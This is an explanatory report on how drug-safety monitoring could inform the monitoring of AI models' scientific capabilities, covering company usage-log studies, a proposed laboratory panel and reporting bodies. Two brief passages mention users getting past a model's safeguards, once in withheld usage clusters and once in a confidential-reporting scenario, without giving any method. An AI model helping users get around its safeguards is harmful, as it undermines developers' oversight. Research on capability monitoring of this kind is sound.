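In October 2025, the Sentinel Initiative counted 405.0 million patients with at least one day of both medical and drug coverage, of whom 138.7 million were still adding data. Some people are counted twice because they changed insurers. The 405.0 million patients had contributed 1.5 billion person-years of data, or less than four years each on average, which is a short time for detecting a harm like cancer.

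Suppose 20,000 people take a new drug for an average of six months, or 10,000 person-years in total, and 30 of them develop liver damage. The rate is 3 cases per 1,000 person-years. If similar patients on an older drug have 15 cases in 10,000 person-years, the new drug may cause an extra 1.5 cases per 1,000 person-years. A monitor can calculate this difference even if no doctor suspected the drug.

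The insurers keep their own records. As the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) explains, each insurer converts its data to a common format. The center sends every insurer the same program. Each insurer runs it on its own computers and returns only summary results, which the center combines.

In one case, the FDA found a published report of an infant whose blood sugar had fallen dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. The agency used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often this happened to them. It combined these figures with spontaneous reports, published cases and poison centre data, then changed the warnings for the whole class of drugs. A monitor of AI would likewise want to start from one striking account and then measure how common such events are.

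So far, Sentinel seems to have been more useful for checking suspected harms than for finding new ones. The FDA advanced 86 studies through the system from 2022 to 2024. In 17 of them it concluded that it didn't need to act, while the system contributed to four changes in drug labels and one withdrawal. The FDA also searches the data for unsuspected harms. By the end of 2024, only two of these searches had produced alerts that it investigated as possible new signals, and it closed both without a full evaluation.

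Insurance claims also lack clinical detail, and a symptom that never leads to a bill doesn't appear in them. The FDA therefore also uses electronic health records for some questions.

### Asking about every patient

British researchers developed another method, prescription-event monitoring, in the early 1980s. Its founder, Inman, had earlier listed the reasons why doctors don't report. His unit in Southampton used National Health Service prescription records to find the first patients, typically about 10,000, who received a new drug from their family doctors. Some months later, it sent each doctor a green form asking about everything, even a broken leg, that had happened to the patient since the first prescription.

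The doctor didn't have to decide whether the drug was responsible, which removed one common reason for not reporting. Doctors usually returned somewhat more than half of the forms, so many outcomes stayed unknown, but the researchers knew how many forms they had sent and could count the missing ones.

Because the forms gave dates, the researchers could compare rates over time. Suppose 10,000 patients take a drug for a month and 60 become dizzy, a rate of 6 per 1,000 patient-months. Then 9,000 of them continue for five more months, and doctors record 90 new cases in those 45,000 patient-months, a rate of 2 per 1,000. The drop in the rate suggests that the drug makes people dizzy when they start taking it, although the illness being treated could also have caused the early dizziness.

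The same approach for AI would mean asking everyone who had used a model to plan an experiment what happened next, even if they had nothing notable to report.

### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI counted

AI developers already have something like prescription records in their logs of who asked a model for what and when. In the autumn of 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a study of how scientists use their models.

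Codreanu and colleagues started with about 15 million anonymized interactions with Google's Gemini models. A classifier removed conversations that were educational or unrelated to work. The researchers then kept only conversations from the occupations in which research is most common, and used a second classifier to separate scientific work from other work in those occupations. They found that scientists mainly used Gemini for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts.

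Logs don't show how much time this saves, so the team also surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. If the seven hours don't already exclude checking, a scientist in that group with the average saving gains about five hours or less. The savings are also self-reported, and software developers have badly misjudged how much time AI saves them.

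About 41% of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall notes that the team recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The backlog still matters for monitoring because, if models suggest more experiments than laboratories can run, a growing share of their advice never gets a result.

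Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions with Claude and its coding tool, Claude Code. All the sessions came from consumer plans, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions, although Anthropic estimates that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on it. Those shares are about 1.2 and 1.7 times its estimated share of researchers' time.

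The study also compared use with capability. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a language model scored how well AI could in theory do each research task. Claude was used two to four times as much for the highest-scoring fifth of tasks as the time researchers spend on them would suggest, and hardly at all for the lowest-scoring fifth, which includes most physical tasks. The 528 researchers surveyed for the study considered generating ideas and collecting data the most important tasks but seldom used Claude for them. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they find hardest.

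A monitor could use this pattern as an inexpensive early warning. If biologists suddenly start bringing a new kind of problem to a model, the model may have become good at solving it, and the change would appear in the logs within weeks. But use can also rise because of a price cut or an advertisement. In fields where results come slowly, scientists may use a model heavily for months before they learn that its advice was bad. A model with low use may still be capable, because one that saves a single stalled project a year in each laboratory would barely affect the totals. The capability scores also came from a language model's judgments rather than from tests.

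OpenAI's sample is smaller but better defined. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists. All had enrolled in a free plan that OpenAI offered to 100,000 researchers at selected institutions (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, 2026). Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. On average, scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request required more expertise.

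That last figure shows how hard it is to infer an answer's quality from a conversation. A follow-up question may mean that the first answer was poor, or that it was interesting enough to pursue. A scientist may also ask nothing further because the answer was useless.

### Scientists judging ideas from their own papers

Surveys let researchers ask scientists directly whether an AI suggestion is any good. In the largest, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers contacted the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints, most of them in biology and medicine. For each paper, a model extracted the scientific puzzle and the background facts, and the researchers removed text that gave away the paper's own hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from what was left. Each scientist received five and rated their novelty, feasibility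 and probability of being true, as well as her own willingness to pursue them.

About one scientist for every 18 preprints took part, 6,749 in all. After excluding careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 people. Participants resembled non-respondents in every respect the team could measure, but people who agree to rate AI's ideas may still be unusually curious about AI.

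Scientists preferred ideas that seemed likely to be true. Each extra point they gave an idea for probability was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to pursue it, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Frequently cited scientists were less willing to pursue any of the AI hypotheses, though they didn't rate them less novel, feasible or probable. A monitor therefore can't assume a rejected suggestion was bad. If laboratories mostly test the suggestions that seem likely to be true, the monitor will learn little from their results about a model's more surprising ideas.

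Bao and colleagues then asked language models to rate the hypotheses with the same instructions. No model's ratings correlated with the experts' above 0.35 on any measure. The experts rated weak ideas harshly, while the models rated nearly everything as acceptable. Two models also rated the AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 out of 9 and the human ones 4.36.

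Companies study their usage logs by having a language model read them. Sorting conversations by topic is much easier than judging whether the advice in them was good, although newer models may judge advice better than older ones. Anyone who wants to use a model for this should first compare its judgments with those of experts or, better still, with the results of experiments.

This survey also has no experimental results. The ratings show what informed people expected of the ideas, and nobody has reported how many of the ideas later turned out to be right.

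### Reading conversations without showing them to anyone

Research conversations can contain unpublished data, trade secrets and patient records. Anthropic therefore studies these conversations with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how it works.

A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, such as "what task is the user working on?" Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the questions for each one. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. For open questions, it groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or users. Researchers see only the descriptions and the counts.

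In 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, design their own studies with this tool. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations in April and May. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. The contracts let the teams publish their findings even if they were inconvenient for Anthropic, which could review them only for privacy, safety, confidentiality and accuracy.

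METR is using its sample to estimate how much time coding agents save. For each task, METR compares Claude's guess of how long the work would have taken without AI with how long it took with AI. METR tested these guesses against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation. Nobody seems to have a similar set of timed laboratory tasks, so researchers studying biologists couldn't yet test the guesses this way.

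The outside teams had much less freedom than Anthropic's own researchers. Nobody on the teams could read a conversation to check whether Claude had classified it correctly. Anthropic's staff normally rewrite their questions many times over several weeks, but each new set of results for outsiders needed a privacy review. The teams therefore practised on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude data. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that bad wording had made the answers unreliable.

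The wording of a question matters because Claude answers even when a conversation contains little evidence. If a researcher asks Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find a problem in every one, however small. A question about laboratory work would need an option such as "the user never mentions a result", which would probably be the most common answer.

The privacy protections seem to work. A group at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released data and failed, although it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. As a result, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, which is good for users but makes rare capabilities harder to find. If one conversation in 50,000 shows a scientist doing something extraordinary with Claude, a sample of 250,000 would contain about five, and the tool might drop them all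 to protect privacy.

Anthropic also withheld or edited clusters that described how users got around its safeguards. The changes affected less than 5% of the conversations in each study, and the company gave the teams its reason for each change. This policy is reasonable for a public release, but a body monitoring dangerous capabilities would need to see those clusters.

### What the logs leave out

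A usage log usually ends before the experiment does, so it may not include the result. Laboratory tests of a new protein still take weeks, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. Someone who gets a design from Claude may have the result a month later and see no reason to tell Claude about it.

The tool may not connect two conversations with the same user. Each study in Anthropic's pilot took a new random sample, and the company has not yet supported research that follows users over time. In an earlier Anthropic study of coding, a sample of about 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions each. Researchers can use such a sample to count tasks, but not to follow a project from the first question to the result.

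Each company also sees only its own product. A chemist may ask Claude and ChatGPT the same question and then follow the advice of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The two companies would see conversations that seem to lead nowhere, and no company would have a record of the advice the chemist followed. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use specialized models, such as those that predict protein structures, about as much as they use coding assistants. Many of those predictions don't appear in chat logs either.

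Anthropic's pilot probably also missed much of the work at drug companies and other commercial laboratories, because it excluded Anthropic's business customers and everyone who uses Claude through other software.

Finally, disappointed users leave. Suppose 100 scientists each try a model on the same number of problems, and it solves 10% of them for 60 scientists and 50% for the other 40, or 26% overall. If the 60 give up after a month, the success rate in the next month's logs will be 50%, although the model hasn't changed.

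The table compares the four samples.

| Study | Whom it covers | What it measures | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codreanu and colleagues | Users behind 15 million Gemini interactions; 637 surveyed scientists | Tasks, time saved, backlogs | Work on other companies' general models, except in the survey |
| Anthropic | 207,049 research sessions on consumer plans; 528 surveyed researchers | Tasks, and how use relates to estimated capability | Business customers, other companies' models |
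| Liao and colleagues | 1,819 academics on a free ChatGPT plan | Tasks, follow-up requests, expectations | Industry, institutions outside the plan |
| Bao and colleagues | 5,259 preprint authors with usable ratings | Opinions of AI hypotheses | Actual use, and whether the hypotheses were right |

The first three studies come from companies that want scientists to use their models. Shan works for OpenAI, Liao is a paid contractor there, and Chatterji works for both OpenAI and Duke University. Liao and colleagues report that 98% of survey respondents expect AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, but the people they studied had signed up for a free AI plan, which OpenAI presents as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research.

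None of this shows that the figures are wrong, and companies do publish unflattering results, such as Google's growing backlog. A larger problem is that each company chooses which questions to ask. A company can easily measure from its logs how much scientists use a model, and a high number is good publicity. It is harder to find out how often the model's advice fails in the laboratory, and that result is less attractive to publish.

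### A six-month trial with social scientists

The closest thing to a panel of researchers seems to be a trial in the social sciences that grew out of a survey of 1,260 social scientists. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) describes the survey, which ran in February and March 2026. About 81% of respondents had tried AI chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

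The company then recruited researchers who hadn't adopted such agents, gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two free months of Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group for six months. According to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), the people with free access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper.

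The team also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own, and these researchers did produce more than people who hadn't. But the early adopters may well have been more productive anyway, so this comparison alone could overstate the agents' effect. For that reason, a panel should assign access at random if it can.

Another problem with the trial, which a panel would share, is that the control group was adopting AI too. Regular use of coding agents among the surveyed social scientists doubled to 40% between March and October. By the end of the trial, 34% of the people with free access used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. The trial therefore compared two groups that differed only somewhat in how much they used AI.

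### A design for a standing panel of laboratories

As of December 2026, nobody seems to run a panel of wet labs that records AI advice and then follows the experiments for a year. The panel described below is only a design, and its numbers are assumptions.

The organisers would draw laboratories at random from lists of recent grants, preprints and biotechnology companies, so that AI enthusiasts couldn't volunteer. They would also invite laboratories that don't use AI. If one laboratory in 20 agreed, close to the response rate in Bao and colleagues' survey, a panel of 200 would require 4,000 invitations. But that survey took about 15 minutes and the panel would last a year, so the organisers would have to pay participants. They should also ask the laboratories that decline a few questions about their size and use of AI, to learn how they differ from those on the panel.

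Once a month, on a random day, someone in each laboratory would get a message asking her to log the next experiment she plans. This would prevent people from picking the problems on which AI did well. Before consulting a model, she would write down her own plan, what result would count as a success and how likely she thinks it is. She would then ask the model, and the software would save its exact version, the files she gave it and its answer. If the answer matched the plan she wrote, a later success would not be evidence of uplift.

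The full log can stay in the laboratory, much as Sentinel's insurers keep their own records. The panel would need only a digital fingerprint of the log and a short summary in a common format. To answer a question, the analysts can send a program to all 200 laboratories and get totals back.

The laboratory then reports the outcome after 3, 6 and 12 months, even if the answer is "not started". With 200 laboratories, one quarter of the year produces 600 logged experiments, and their results might look like this:

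| | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 30 | 100 | 190 |
| Failed or abandoned | 170 | 300 | 380 |
| No result yet | 400 | 200 | 30 |
| Success rate among those with a result | 15% | 25% | 33% |
| Lowest and highest possible final rate | 5% to 72% | 17% to 50% | 32% to 37% |

Failures come in sooner than successes here, so the success rate after three months is less than half the eventual one. The range in the last row, which counts unfinished experiments first as failures and then as successes, is safer to publish. It rules out almost nothing after three months, but after a year it is narrow enough to be useful. The three-month check is still worth making, because people remember what they did and a laboratory can repeat a surprising result before it throws the materials away.

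To compare two generations of models, the software would randomly assign each experiment to an older or a newer one. Both models would have the same users, and the organisers would compare the results of experiments at the same age. With 300 experiments per model, a trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 33% to 44%. A smaller improvement would take several quarters to detect, and the newer model might have been replaced by then. The organisers should keep an open-weight model in the panel as a fixed comparison, since no company can withdraw it.

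The organisers can also give each new model last year's problems with the same files, provided the results are still unpublished and no developer has trained on them. This is informative only when the new model recommends something a laboratory has already tried.

Randomly assigning experiments to one of two models doesn't measure uplift over working without AI. To measure that, the panel would have to assign some experiments to be done with only books, search engines and colleagues. METR's experience with software developers suggests that people will resist this or secretly break the rule. They might tolerate it for one experiment in five, which would give about 480 experiments without AI a year. The organisers would also have to record how often people broke the rule.

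### Costs and blind spots

Logging an experiment might take half an hour, and each of the three updates 15 minutes. For 2,400 experiments a year, that is 3,000 hours of scientists' time, or $300,000 at $100 an hour. Five staff to chase updates, code the tasks and visit laboratories might cost $1 million. Paying independent laboratories to repeat 60 of the most important successes at $10,000 each would add $600,000. Excluding the cost of the models, the total is about $1.9 million a year, less than 1% of the sum that OpenAI has committed to outside research through 2027. These are rough guesses, and repeating a difficult animal experiment could cost far more than $10,000.

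For this money, the panel would provide a success rate that counts failures and abandoned projects, for any model the laboratories use. No company can calculate that from its logs. The panel could also show how the rate differs between beginners and experienced scientists, though the groups would be small. If 25% of the experiments came from beginners, each quarterly comparison of two models would include only 75 beginner experiments per model.

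The panel would change what it measures. Scientists who have to write down a plan before they ask a model may ask better questions or become more sceptical of the answers. Laboratories with disappointing results may also drop out. The company logs have the same problem, but the panel's organisers would know which laboratories had left and could ask them why.

The panel is weakest at detecting rare events. By the rule of three, 2,400 experiments give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of something that happens in 1 experiment in 800. The panel would probably miss anything much rarer. Experiments from the same laboratory resemble each other, so the real limit is somewhat worse than 1 in 800.

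The panel should therefore work alongside voluntary reports, as Sentinel did with the beta-blockers. If a few scientists report that a new model can rescue failed protein crystals, the organisers could ask every panel laboratory that grows crystals to try the model on its next failure and record the result. Thirty attempts with known outcomes would give a first estimate of how often it works.

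## How early drug monitoring has caught harms

Voluntary reports have exposed some drug harms within months of launch and missed others for years. The difference depends mostly on how rare the harm normally is, how soon it appears after a patient takes the drug and how easily a doctor can recognise it.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s. Its use spread to about 50 countries, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (Lenz and Knapp, 1962) reports that two German doctors described a new type of malformation in 1960, and that in 1961 doctors in many places noticed it becoming more common. Many of the babies had very short or missing arms or legs. In Hamburg, 0.17% of newborns had such malformations, while other kinds had not increased.

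Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, spent months questioning the families of babies with birth defects. On November 11, 1961, the mother of a girl born without arms told him that she had taken Contergan, a German brand of thalidomide (Scientific American, *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*). A week later, Lenz told a conference that 41 of 46 mothers of such babies had taken thalidomide early in pregnancy, according to Sydney University Press. The manufacturer withdrew the drug before the end of the month (DW, *Thalidomide survivors still struggle 60 years on*, 2021). The best-known warning in English, McBride's *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities* (1961), appeared in *The Lancet* only on December 16. It reported that almost 20% of babies exposed to the drug had multiple severe abnormalities, whereas about 1.5% of all babies have some abnormality.

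Neither doctor had a proper comparison group, but the effect was so large that weak evidence was enough. Lenz's figure doesn't show how many mothers of healthy babies had taken thalidomide. Even if half of them had, the odds of having taken it would have been about eight times as high among the mothers of affected babies.

Thalidomide was still withdrawn far too late. By the time it left most markets in 1961 and 1962, some 10,000 affected children had been born, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. The link was hard to spot because women took the drug months before they gave birth, and a single doctor might see only one or two cases. A regional register could have revealed the problem sooner. At Hamburg's rate, 10,000 births would include 17 babies with a malformation that most doctors had never seen. Geography was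 also a strong clue, since West Germany had thousands of cases and East Germany had none.

Governments created the reporting schemes after the thalidomide disaster. Britain set up its Committee on the Safety of Drugs, and the United States strengthened the FDA, as *The History of Thalidomide* recounts. In 1968 ten countries began pooling their reports in a World Health Organization programme, which had 165 members by 2019, according to *WHODrug*.

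### RotaShield

On August 31, 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first American vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In trials before the licence, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the manufacturer listed the condition on the package insert. A search term for it was also added to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*.

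Investigators began a study in 19 states on May 27, 1999, after only nine reports of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, in infants who had received a rotavirus vaccine (*Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*). By July 7 there were 15 reports, and on July 16 the CDC recommended suspending use of the vaccine, less than 11 months after it was licensed.

Those 15 reports did not show that the vaccine caused extra cases. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* estimates that 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition in the week after a dose by chance alone, based on about 1.5 million doses given and New York's normal rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year. VAERS had 11 comparable cases. The CDC worried because doctors report only some of the cases they see. If they had reported half, the true number would have been 22, more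 than expected by chance.

The timing was more suspicious, because 12 of the 15 infants became ill in the first week after a dose and only one in the second. Chance alone would have produced similar numbers in both weeks. But doctors are also more likely to suspect a vaccine given three days ago than one given ten days ago, which could explain some of the difference.

Early data from other sources also suggested a higher rate after vaccination, but they were just as limited. At the health organisation Kaiser Permanente in northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants (95% interval 0.7 to 50), an estimate based on one infant. Minnesota had a similar rate, based on three infants.

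The CDC acted anyway because delaying vaccination would do little harm. The next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, and better data were due before then. Those data confirmed the suspicion. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that the risk of intussusception was 20 to 30 times normal in the two weeks after the first dose. That meant one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants, too few for the original trials to detect reliably. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

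The RotaShield case is therefore a success for voluntary reporting, but monitors already knew from the trials what to look for, and researchers needed other studies to establish the risk.

### Rofecoxib

The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) went on sale in 1999 and caused heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among the older people who take arthritis drugs, so a doctor whose patient had one could blame age, smoking or high blood pressure. In a later trial called APPROVe, the drug caused 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. At that rate, a doctor with 30 patients on the drug would have expected about half an extra case over the length of the trial, and could not have told which cases the drug had caused.

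The first strong evidence that the painkiller rofecoxib might cause heart attacks came from the VIGOR trial, whose results reached the FDA in June 2000. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib, compared with 0.1% of those on another painkiller, naproxen. Because the trial had no placebo group, the result could mean that rofecoxib was harmful or that naproxen protected the heart, and many people initially favored the second explanation. The label carried a warning from April 2002. In September 2004, the placebo-controlled trial APPROVe showed the harm clearly, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug that month.

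Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, reconstructed what monitors could have seen at the time about rofecoxib. In health records covering 30 million Europeans, people taking the drug had 4.5 times the usual rate of heart attacks by the third quarter of 2000. The ratio later settled at about 2. In VigiBase, which collects spontaneous reports, the signal appeared only in the last quarter of 2004, after rofecoxib was withdrawn. Of the 2,422 heart attacks reported there, 93% had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the warnings. Lawyers filed many of the American reports, according to *Reverse translation of adverse event reports*.

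The four-year gap is probably an overestimate. Patadia and colleagues searched VigiBase for "acute myocardial infarction" and two related terms, but apparently not for "myocardial infarction", which is a separate term in the medical vocabulary. They found no reports before late 2003, although American doctors had been reporting heart attacks in patients on rofecoxib since the drug's early years. The health-record analysis also didn't adjust for differences between users and non-users, and getting access to such records can take six months to a year.

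A British reconstruction gives a more cautious date. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, compared current users of rofecoxib with people who had stopped taking it, and found a clear increase in heart attacks, strokes and heart failure three years after launch. A second method, which compared each patient's last three months before the event with earlier periods, gave a clear result after two years. This method may exaggerate a new drug's risk, because patients are more likely to be taking the drug in later months than in earlier ones whether or not it harms them. Even a warning after three years would have come more than two years before the drug was withdrawn.

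### Myocarditis after mRNA vaccines

The FDA authorised the first two mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in December 2020. Their phase III trials had reported no serious cardiovascular events, according to *Myocarditis and pericarditis*. By June 2021, VAERS had received 1,226 reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after 296 million doses (*Myocarditis after COVID‐19 mRNA vaccination*).

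Four reports per million doses was enough to be worrying, even though not all of them described confirmed or early cases. Ordinary viral myocarditis affects 1 to 10 people in 100,000 a year, according to *Disentangling a Thorny Issue*. At that rate, roughly 57 to 570 cases would occur by chance in the week after 296 million doses. The reported cases were also concentrated among young men shortly after the second dose, which coincidence could hardly explain.

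Active systems then measured the risk. *Machine learning-assisted mRNA vaccine pharmacovigilance* describes how Israel's national monitoring quickly identified the signal, and how a large Israeli health organisation found 2.13 cases per 100,000 vaccinated people. The CDC used VAERS together with the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on the records of health organisations. In *Disentangling a Thorny Issue*, the rate calculated from VAERS reports was only 0.38 per 100,000. The two figures cover different populations and case definitions, but one would expect such a gap if most cases went unreported. Once the reports had shown whom to study, health records gave a better estimate of how often the harm occurred.

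Early detection did not guarantee early warnings. *Real-time pharmacovigilance and cardiac risk communication during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign* found that the Israeli public learned about myocarditis only after considerable delay. South Korea's authority recognised the link between vaccination and myocarditis on March 14, 2022. According to *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, repeated testing of the country's health data could have produced a signal by September 30, 2021. That would have been more than five months earlier, but still after the American reports.

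### From the first report to withdrawal

These cases are famous, so they may not be typical. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, by Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, reports a search for every medicine withdrawn for safety reasons between 1950 and 2014. The table gives the median delays.

| Interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
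| Launch to first published report of the reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The delay from first report to withdrawal ranged from 1 to 15 years for the middle half of all the products. Reactions to newer drugs were published sooner, but faster reports didn't consistently lead to faster withdrawals. The researchers suggest that regulators had trouble deciding whether the drug had caused the reported reactions.

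Case reports were the best available evidence for 71% of the withdrawals, and randomized trials for only 6%. The share based on case reports fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008. The last group contains only 26 drugs, all withdrawn within a few years of launch, so it may not represent that period well.

The study can't show how often case reports are right, because it leaves out the drugs that stayed on the market after a false alarm.

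### How many signals hold up

*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) examined 603 potential signals that the FDA had published from 2008 to 2019. Of the 413 that the agency had resolved, 78% led to some regulatory action, nearly always a change to the label. But FDA staff had already selected these signals from a much larger number of suspicions, so the 78% doesn't measure how often an initial suspicion leads to action.

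EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). It closed 74% without validating them and sent 33, or about 3%, to its safety committee. National regulators sent another 27. By the end of the year, the committee had finished assessing 39 of these 60 signals and recommended new product information for 26. Drug monitors can therefore expect to discard most early suspicions, but those that pass expert review often lead to a warning.

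A regulator's warning may be mistaken. The researchers found relevant published studies for 57 of the resolved FDA signals, but those studies supported the agency's decision for only 17 of them. The FDA may have had unpublished evidence, or it may have acted on too little evidence. A rare reaction may also never produce enough cases for a good study.

### What reports can detect

Reports work best when an event is normally rare, looks unusual and follows the drug within days. Suppose a million people take a drug that causes 100 extra cases of an illness. If the illness normally affects 5 people in a million, there will be 105 cases, and even if doctors report only a tenth of them, the ten or so reports will stand out. If it normally affects 10,000 people in a million, there will be about 10,100 cases. That increase is no larger than ordinary chance variation, so a monitor could miss it even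 if doctors reported every case.

The EMA's list of signals for 2025 fits this pattern. It includes two effects that a patient or doctor can hardly overlook: eyelash growth with one cancer drug and skin reactions around tattoos with several others. Both signals led to new product information.

An event does not need all three features to be noticed. Thalidomide's effects appeared months after exposure, but the malformations were so unusual that doctors eventually noticed them. Intussusception was not extremely rare, affecting about one infant in 2,000 to 3,000, but its timing made the link to vaccination noticeable. Heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib were common and hard to connect to the drug, so monitors needed comparison groups to detect the harm.

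### Which AI capabilities reports would catch

Nobody has tested these methods on AI, but the drug cases suggest which capabilities people would report. The best candidate is helping a novice complete a task that used to require a specialist, such as getting a difficult protein to crystallize in her first week. She and her colleagues would notice at once, and they would know which model she had used.

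Monitors would still need to know how often novices succeed without AI, as a few did in Active Site's trial. As with RotaShield, they should calculate how many cases to expect by chance before deciding that a count is high.

Reports could probably also reveal a capability that only one group of users can get from a model. If a model helps experienced crystallographers but nobody else, its average success rate will barely change. But several similar reports from crystallographers would show a monitor where to look, as the reports on young men did for myocarditis.

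A small rise in everyone's success rate would be much harder to detect. Suppose a new model raises the success rate of routine cloning experiments from 60% to 66%. A laboratory that runs 50 a year would have three more successes. Its scientists would probably credit practice or a better batch of enzymes, and few would file a report. Across thousands of laboratories, the improvement could matter more than a few spectacular rescues. A trial would need about 1,000 experiments with the model and 1,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Comparing the model with another model instead would create the same ambiguity as in VIGOR, because a higher success rate could mean that the other model gave harmful advice.

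Reports would probably also miss capabilities whose results take years to appear. If a model is unusually good at choosing which protein a new drug should target, the first convincing evidence may come from a clinical trial long after the developer has withdrawn the model. By then, hundreds of people will have made other decisions that affected the result.

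## Who collects the evidence and what a warning leads to

After thalidomide, governments decided who should collect reports on medicines, but nobody has decided this for AI capabilities. If a novice crystallized a difficult protein with a model's help, she would have no obvious place to report it, and it isn't clear who would check the report or act on it.

### Four possible collectors

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 American reporting systems, covering products from drugs to aircraft, to work out how to design one for AI. Its examples suggest four candidates to collect the evidence: the developers, a government body, an independent institute, and a confidential scheme like the one pilots use.

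Developers could start collecting evidence immediately, since they already have users' conversations and can change a model the same day they find a problem. But each developer sees only how its own product is used, and has a reason to play down reports that its model is dangerous and publicise those that it is highly capable.

A government body can order companies to hand over records and can keep dangerous details secret, but it may not have the staff to use the records. Gailmard and colleagues point out that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. Reports are also expensive to process. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyberattacks will cost the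 US government billions of dollars over ten years. That scheme covers 16 sectors of the economy, so one for laboratory AI should cost far less.

An independent institute would have good precedents. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, the US defence research agency DARPA and Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre that still receives reports of software flaws and coordinates repairs. In medicine, an academic project called RADAR found reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials and routine reports had missed. An institute could compare models from every company, but it would depend on funders for money and on developers for access.

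The pilots' scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, separates the people who collect reports from the people who punish mistakes. Pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which publishes anonymized versions and has no power to suspend a pilot's certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has that power, but it gives pilots who report immunity from some penalties. A scientist who got a model to give her a procedure it should have refused could likewise report to a body that has no control over her account. But NASA can promise immunity only because the FAA honours it, so an AI scheme would need the same agreement from every developer. The immunity shouldn't cover anyone who was trying to cause harm.

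The best arrangement would probably have an independent institute collect reports in confidence, as NASA does, while developers supply the usage figures that the reports lack and keep old models available for testing. The government would receive the serious cases and keep the power to compel a company to act.

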